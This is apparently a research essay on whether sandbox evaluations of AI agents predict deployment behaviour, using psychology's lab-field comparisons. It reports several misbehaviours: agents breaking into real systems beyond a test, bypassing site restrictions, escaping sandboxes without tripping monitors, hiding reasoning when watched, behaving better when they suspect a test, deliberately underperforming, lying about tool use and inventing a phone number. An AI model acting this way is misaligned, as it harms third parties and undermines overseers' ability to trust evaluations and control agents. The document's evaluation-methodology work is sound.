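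The task, context and outcome can still differ between sandbox and deployment as much as they do between laboratory and field studies of people. Most sandbox figures are levels, such as how often an agent breaks a rule, rather than effects, such as how much that rate changes when a developer replaces the model. Psychology's lab-field correlations compare effects, so they can't be used to predict whether an agent's failure rate in a sandbox will match its failure rate in deployment.

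Nobody seems to have compiled matched sandbox and deployment measurements across many kinds of agent behaviour. A few separate comparisons exist, and they differ a lot in quality.

### The same code, judged twice

The cleanest comparison changes only the outcome measure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 past problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests score each agent's solution. In a March 2026 comparison, four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

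Maintainers are also inconsistent. When they reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted years before, they approved only 68%. Even after adjustment for this, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, although both judged the same code.

Improvement from one model to the next is an effect, and the evidence on whether automatic tests predict its size is mixed. The automatic score and the maintainers' score both rose over time. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of solutions that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, while the number that maintainers would accept hardly changed. Most of the gain came from code that worked but was too poorly written to merge. Across all five models, the automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' score, with a standard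 error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show that the tests exaggerate progress.

The reviews were also hypothetical, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism as a human programmer would. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

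OpenAI points out that the automatic tests in coding benchmarks can also be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. The maintainers found overly strict tests in only one of the 27 problems where they looked for them, so strictness probably had little effect on these results.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, developed Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic opened a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic said one reason was to see how the simulated research carried over to the real world.

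Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop and lost money, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that the model also turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that simulated tests miss how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure.

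Business performance was worse in the real shop than in the simulation. With only one shop and one model, the comparison cannot show whether the models that do best in the simulation also do best in practice. Some of the gap may come from the shop's unusual customers, AI researchers who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper.

The shop later made money, though people could still manipulate the agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic had changed both the model and its tools by then, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the better model.

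### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI has produced the closest thing to matched pairs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in its real conversations. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

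Most of this is ordinary chat rather than the long tasks that agents perform, although the models could use some tools. The table gives six of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
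| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is for the rates themselves, not for changes in them. Because the rates range from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000, a forecaster gets much of that correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common.

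In the paper's figures for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases (27 cases), the simulation's forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.89. Without any simulation, the previous model's rate in real use correlates with the new model's at about 0.83. The researchers' preregistered test gave a similar result. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming no change, and its forecast was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

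The same 27 cases also allow a comparison of effects, which here are the changes in rate from one model to the next. Simulated and actual changes correlate at about 0.60 on the logarithmic scale, or about 0.54 without extremism, which was so rare that a few instances could multiply its rate. Levels therefore agreed much better than effects, because rates differ widely and consistently between kinds of misbehaviour but mostly change little between successive models.

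The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of the 27 cases, including 12 of the 13 where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Sorting by the simulated change is more useful to a forecaster, because nobody knows in advance which actual changes will be large. The direction was right for 10 of the 12 larger simulated changes and 10 of the 15 smaller ones. Mitchell's data showed a similar pattern, with small laboratory effects changing sign most often. The 27 changes are not independent, because they involve only nine kinds of content, and the rate for GPT-5.1, for example, is the end of one change and the start of the next.

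OpenAI's more usual test uses prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. It correctly predicted the direction of only seven of the 13 large changes. Three of its six wrong predictions were ties on extremism, where the test recorded no failures by any model. Without those ties, it was right on seven of ten, which is still worse than the replayed conversations. Hard prompts help developers find failures, but a model that handles them better will not necessarily misbehave less often in ordinary use.

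Williams and colleagues could also vary one feature at a time, which Coppock and Green had not found in any of their pairings. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the model and the conversations matched, so any difference from its record in deployment had to come from the simulated environment. When they replayed the previous model's conversations instead, any further difference came from the change in what users had asked. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference between the simulation and the live service, which they have since fixed.

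There are two reasons to discount these results a little. First, the same automatic grader judged both simulation and reality, so a systematic mistake by the grader would make the two look more alike, as a shared questionnaire can in a laboratory and an office. Second, the researchers revised their forecasts. They registered one set before GPT-5.4's release and a revised set afterwards, before they looked at the outcomes. They then found errors that had favoured their method. Correcting these weakened the evidence for its advantage over the hard prompts from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the researchers say the final result does not count as confirmatory.

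People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so the team also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An old sample of real use gives a rough idea of which failures are common, but it is a weak guide to small differences between models.

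### Agents with access to real systems

Replaying is harder when an agent can act, because an unreleased agent that reruns an employee's old task on live systems may delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated run side by side and was asked to identify the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator was basic and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

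One study used about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, a coding agent. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real runs. However, reproducing a model's known behaviour is easier than predicting a new model's, and the simulator could copy from the record of the earlier runs.

Other evidence comes from test agents that reached the real internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while leaving the model's internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

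The exercise behind that rate had real consequences, so it was not a proper sandbox. It was not deployment either, because the exercise was artificial and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that ordinary customers' models have. The rate therefore does not show how often Mythos 5 would attack a stranger while doing office work.

AISI's researchers then recreated the incident in simulation. Coppock and Green had recommended this order for laboratory research, starting from the field. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same pattern as in the original incident. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The behaviour occurred in both settings, which is weak agreement on direction. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in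 other companies' models.

In four incidents, Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests run by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a failure rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and even fewer involved hacking.

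The best evidence about behaviour on ordinary websites is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have, working around restrictions to reach data, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. The cases show that such actions happen outside isolated sandboxes, but the report gives no rate that can be compared with a sandbox rate, so it supports no conclusion about rank or size.

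*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. AISI has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests less like deployment.

Some sandbox measurements have no counterpart in deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can catch an agent that misbehaves. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures for the weakest of the simulated sandboxes. When a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to break out, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped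 unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. It is unclear which of these two figures should be compared with a rate from deployment, where users seldom ask an agent to break out of anything.

### Models that suspect a test

A capable model can often detect from the task that it is being tested, although evaluators would prefer that it couldn't. This test awareness corresponds to the scrutiny term in List's sum.

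Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable conventional tests are. They showed complete records to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning during the task, mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) or discussed how it might be graded or overseen.

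| Source of the records | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning discussed grading or oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked. Often it could tell from the format alone, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". The last two columns are more relevant because they cover what the model wrote while working, but they miss any suspicion it did not write down.

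Newer models seem more suspicious that they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure that 凤凰网科技 also reports. The figure doesn't measure whether the model believed this, or whether and in which direction it changed its behavior. There is also no matching figure from deployment. If the model considered the same possibility in most of its real work, the 96% would do little to distinguish the two settings.

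To measure the effect of suspecting a test, researchers have to compare a model's behaviour with and without that suspicion, ideally by adding or removing clues at random while keeping the task the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both break a rule in 2% of runs when they suspect a test and in 6% when they do not. If the older model suspects a test in 40% of sandbox runs, it would break the rule in 4.4% of them. If the newer one suspects a test in 96% of sandbox runs, it would break the rule in 2.2%. The violation rate in the sandbox would halve, but in deployment, where both models rarely suspect a test, both would break the rule nearly 6% of the time.

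Test awareness can therefore distort effects as well as levels if it varies between models. After the hacking incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being tested.

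There is some direct evidence that suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called this a "moderate effect", according to Upstox, and did not think the effect had hidden any important problems. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. This changed what monitors could see, but the agents' actions may or may not have changed too.

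Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed those choices, by how much, or whether for better or worse. The objection is fair, because in those transcripts the model could have behaved much better than it otherwise would have, or it could have made small changes with no bearing on safety.

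Suspicion that it is being tested can make a model look safer than it is, but the hacking incidents suggest that it can also make a model look more dangerous. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and a model that treats its targets as simulated has less reason to hold back. A sandbox could therefore overstate how often the model would attack people it recognizes as real.

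In AISI's recreated version, however, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a sandbox as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that nothing is real.

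## Judging which sandbox findings about agents will hold in deployment

Nobody has compiled pairs of sandbox and deployment results for agents, so there is no way to look up how often sandbox findings hold in deployment. Psychology's figures can't serve as an estimate, because they are correlations across topics like leadership, memory and aggression in people, not software. The reasons behind those figures may be more useful. If large laboratory effects seldom change sign in the field for a reason that also applies to agents, large sandbox effects should seldom change sign in deployment. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) already relates the external validity of behavioural tests on language models to the economists' dispute over laboratory and field results.

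### Psychology's moderators applied to agents

Large effects seldom change sign, mainly because they have to shift a long way to cross zero. That is arithmetic, so it should hold for agents too. In OpenAI's replayed conversations, predictions of larger changes were more accurate than predictions of smaller ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

Sampling error makes small differences even less dependable. Suppose one model completes 70% of its tasks and another 50%, both in the sandbox and in deployment. With 100 sandbox runs each, the weaker model would come out ahead less than 1% of the time. Now suppose one model leaks a password in 0.3% of runs and the other in 0.2%. Even with 1,000 runs each, the sandbox would rank them in the wrong order about 25% of the time and show a tie another 17%. Rankings based on large differences in competence should therefore hold better than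 rankings based on small differences in rare behavior.

Test tasks that resemble the real work seem to predict deployment behavior better, at least in chat. OpenAI's forecasts were more accurate when they started from recent private conversations than from an old public collection. For agents that use tools, the support for this is mostly argument. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one of their invented examples, a prompt tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would find the news in an email, among lunch plans, chat messages and a fire safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself.

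They concede that their evidence is preliminary. Hypothetical scenarios predicted the direction of nudge effects in people, so questionnaires might correctly rank models by how often they misbehave, even if the estimated rates are wrong.

A sandbox can also look realistic and still lack the feature that matters. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, imagine a robot arm that passes many simulated tests but makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulation idealized how the gripper gives way under pressure, a flaw that better graphics would not have fixed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves work that an ordinary coding test leaves out. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but it made up a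 phone number for the review process. Writing the app cost $25 of the $1,000 total, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

The evidence for matching outcome measures is better, at least for absolute scores. Agents scored much lower when software maintainers judged their code than when automatic tests did. Grading can also make scores too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark whose overly strict grading had underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. It also points out that a pass-or-fail score treats a small syntax error the same as deleting an entire branch of a project's code. It is less clear whether mismatched measures also distort the differences between models, because a grader that is equally strict with every model leaves those differences intact.

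Behaviour that depends little on who is watching should also carry over better, but this is only plausible by analogy, because nobody has tested whether sandbox and deployment agree more for such behaviour. A model deciding whether to break a rule may act differently if it suspects a test, while a model trying to fix a bug will probably do much the same either way. Suspecting a test can still affect how well a model performs, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty.

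Health programmes often worked less well when the larger trial changed who delivered them or how much support the staff received. The closest equivalent for an agent is its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain that a small change in the scaffold can alter an early action, which changes what the agent sees next and therefore the rest of the run. Such changes can even affect how models rank against each other.

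The table gives a verdict on each feature and a result that would support it.

| Feature | Status for agents | What a compilation should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large effect | Supported for direction, by few data | Gaps of 20 points in task completion keep their order more often than gaps of under a point in rare misconduct |
| Tasks close to real use | Supported for chat; plausible for agents with tools | Replayed real tasks predict changes better than invented ones |
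| Same outcome measure | Supported for levels; plausible for effects | Agreement improves when the same people judge the work in both settings |
| Little dependence on being watched | Plausible by analogy | Clues that reveal a test change rule-breaking more than coding skill |
| Same scaffold | Supported for levels; plausible for effects | A new scaffold weakens agreement even with the same model and tasks |
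| Work-related topic | Unsupported | No advantage for office tasks once the other features match |

Even if the expectation about competence came true, the reason would be unclear, because differences in competence tend to be larger than differences in misconduct, easier to measure and less sensitive to observation. Compilers could separate these reasons by including small differences in competence and large differences in misconduct.

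### Where people and agents differ

Psychologists can pool decades of studies because people change slowly, but developers replace their models every few months. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025. They judged it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, meaning that they know what they are and what situation they are in. Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, which is narrower than situational awareness but suggests that this judgment is out of date.

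*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. A compilation of studies could still show which kinds of sandbox difference tend to hold in deployment, and that pattern could outlast any one model. Researchers can test whether it does by basing predictions on older models and checking them on the newest. If the pattern changes with every generation, psychology's approach will be of little use for forecasting.

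Behaviour in deployment also changes between model releases. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A researcher who measures one model in March and another in June could therefore mistake ordinary drift for a difference between the models.

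Models can recognize that they are being tested, much as people in laboratories usually know that researchers are studying them. But models seem to be getting better at it, so comparisons of sandbox and deployment results from older models may understate how much this distorts sandbox findings. Training makes the distortion worse. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. The closest human equivalent to a model trained this way is an experienced survey respondent on MTurk.

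It is harder to find a human equivalent for many copies of one model. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading an unusual order, about ten will misread it. If 1,000 copies of a model share a single 1% chance of having a weakness that makes them misread it, usually none will, but occasionally all 1,000 will. The average is ten errors in both cases, but when the copies fail, they make 100 times that many. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a related failure, in which simulated participants could not reproduce the "wisdom of crowds" because their errors were not independent.

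In a compilation, a million runs of one model are still evidence about only one model. A sandbox with a single agent is also limited in what it can show, because in deployment copies of the model may work together, compete or pass on one another's mistakes.

These objections rule out borrowing psychology's correlations or its explanations about human motives. They apply much less to the expectations about effect size and outcome measures, which mostly follow from how measurement works.

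### An instruction that backfires

A sandbox effect could change sign in deployment. For example, a company might worry that its agent sometimes deletes files users want to keep, and add an instruction to ask the user before deleting anything.

Without an instruction to ask the user before deleting files, the agent deletes a wanted file in 4% of tasks, both in the sandbox and in deployment. With the instruction, the agent becomes less careful because the user now has the final say, and it proposes a bad deletion in 10% of tasks. The sandbox's simulated user reads every request and approves one bad deletion in ten, while real users are busy and approve six in ten. The instruction therefore lowers the rate of bad deletions from 4% to 1% of tasks in the sandbox but raises it to 6% in deployment.

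| Setting | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | 4% | 10% × 0.1 = 1% | −3 points |
| Deployment | 4% | 10% × 0.6 = 6% | +2 points |

The sandbox predicts the original level perfectly but gets the effect of the instruction backwards. The model is the same in both settings, and the reversal can occur without the model detecting a test. It comes entirely from the simulated user, so the company could have found it in the sandbox by varying how carefully that user reads. The instruction does harm once users approve more than 40% of bad requests.

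### Collecting agent pairs

Most recent proposals judge whether a study's design is good enough to support a claim about deployment. In the review by Uuk and colleagues, three authors rated each study's external validity, or whether its findings would generalize, and no study rated high. Singh and colleagues would allow a claim about deployment to be only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under that rule, a thorough test of an agent's skill would not make up for a missing test of whether the agent can escape its restrictions.

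This is a sensible rule for approving a dangerous system, but it does not predict what the system will do. A finding with a poor realism rating may still hold. In all six of Anderson and Bushman's comparisons, laboratory effects on aggression had the same direction in the field, although critics had dismissed the laboratory research as artificial. Someone has to check the ratings against pairs of actual results.

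A different problem, which Reynolds (2026) raises in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, is that two sound studies may not support a combined conclusion. For example, a benchmark might show that a model answers legal questions well from supplied texts, and a law firm might show that its lawyers catch most errors in AI-drafted memos. Neither result supports the other if the firm uses a different system on different questions. Reynolds suggests checking that any results being combined match in the object studied, population, conditions, outcome and period. Compilers could record these five items for both findings in each pair.

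Researchers should choose the behaviours and contrasts before seeing any results. A contrast is the comparison that produces the effect, such as an old model against a new one, or an agent with and without an instruction. They should also specify what is being compared. Zhu and colleagues distinguish comparing two models in the same scaffold from comparing two complete products, each with its own scaffold, since the better product may contain the weaker model. Choosing in advance makes it harder to pick flattering cases, but mistakes are still possible. Williams and colleagues registered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, an error that happened to favour their method.

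The next step is to run the same contrast in the sandbox and in deployment. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, prove that two studies can show whether an effect generalizes only if they make the same comparison and measure the outcome the same way. Otherwise, a difference in design can look like a difference between settings. Adding studies doesn't solve this, because it averages out random error but not the design differences. In deployment, a developer could randomly assign real tasks to the two conditions during the same weeks, which would also keep drift from biasing the comparison.

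Demonstrations on real platforms cannot easily provide a deployment effect to compare with the sandbox effect. Kapoor and colleagues say such tests are too few and too variable to rank models, and a single published app offers no comparison at all. The demonstrations are useful for showing what an agent can do under good conditions and for revealing obstacles that a sandbox should include.

Compilers should then report every pair, even if one result is too uncertain to have a clear sign. They should also list contrasts that were never deployed because the sandbox result was bad. Losing those pairs narrows the range of sandbox results, which could lower the correlation.

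Agent researchers can vary one dimension at a time more easily than researchers who study people. Covering every combination in Coppock and Green's hypothetical example takes 16 experiments. Recruiting people for that many is expensive, but a developer can rerun the same model with a different simulated user, scaffold, grader or task wording and keep everything else the same. Task wording is included because language models can be sensitive to it. If sandbox and deployment results still differ, records of each step the agent took may show why. Kirgis and colleagues used such records to find errors made by the simulated customers in a test of airline service agents.

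### How many pairs and runs

A dozen pairs would settle very little. The table shows what different samples could establish if the pairs were independent.

| Aim | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate a correlation of 0.70 | 12 pairs | 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.91 |
| Estimate a correlation of 0.70 | 40 pairs | 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Estimate a reversal rate of 20% | About 60 pairs | Within 10 percentage points |
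| Distinguish reversal rates of 10% and 30% | About 60 pairs in each group | 80% chance of detecting the difference |

The last row matters most for expectations about agents. Testing whether large differences reverse less often than small ones would take about 120 pairs, several times as many as the first compilation in psychology had.

Related pairs provide less information than independent ones. Suppose 40 pairs consist of ten behaviours, each measured for four closely related models. A common rule of thumb divides the number of pairs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pairs in each cluster and ρ is how strongly results within a cluster resemble one another. With k = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 40 pairs provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval around 0.70 widens to roughly 0.31 to 0.89. Adding a new behaviour or an unrelated model therefore helps more than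 adding another version of the same model.

Each pair also needs enough runs to measure its own effect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between misbehaviour rates of 2% and 4% requires about 1,140 runs per condition. With two conditions in each of two settings, 40 pairs would take about 180,000 runs. A company like OpenAI, whose study covered several times as many conversations, could run that many. Outside researchers could run the sandbox half, but they would need a developer's cooperation for the deployment half.

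Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, an evaluator still has about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 300 runs, so a clean result cannot rule out that rate. In a service that handles a million tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 cases daily. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest oversampling situations that tend to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for this. The method works only if old conversations contain the relevant kind of trouble, and a new model with new tools may fail in ways that no earlier user could have provoked.

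For the most dangerous behaviours, such as an agent copying itself to escape control, Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be impossible under responsible research practices. Because nobody should release an agent to see whether it escapes, a compilation of paired sandbox and deployment results would consist mainly of milder behaviours, such as deleting files or ignoring an instruction. Even if the paired results agreed closely, extending that finding to behaviours too dangerous to test would be a forecast without any paired results to support it.
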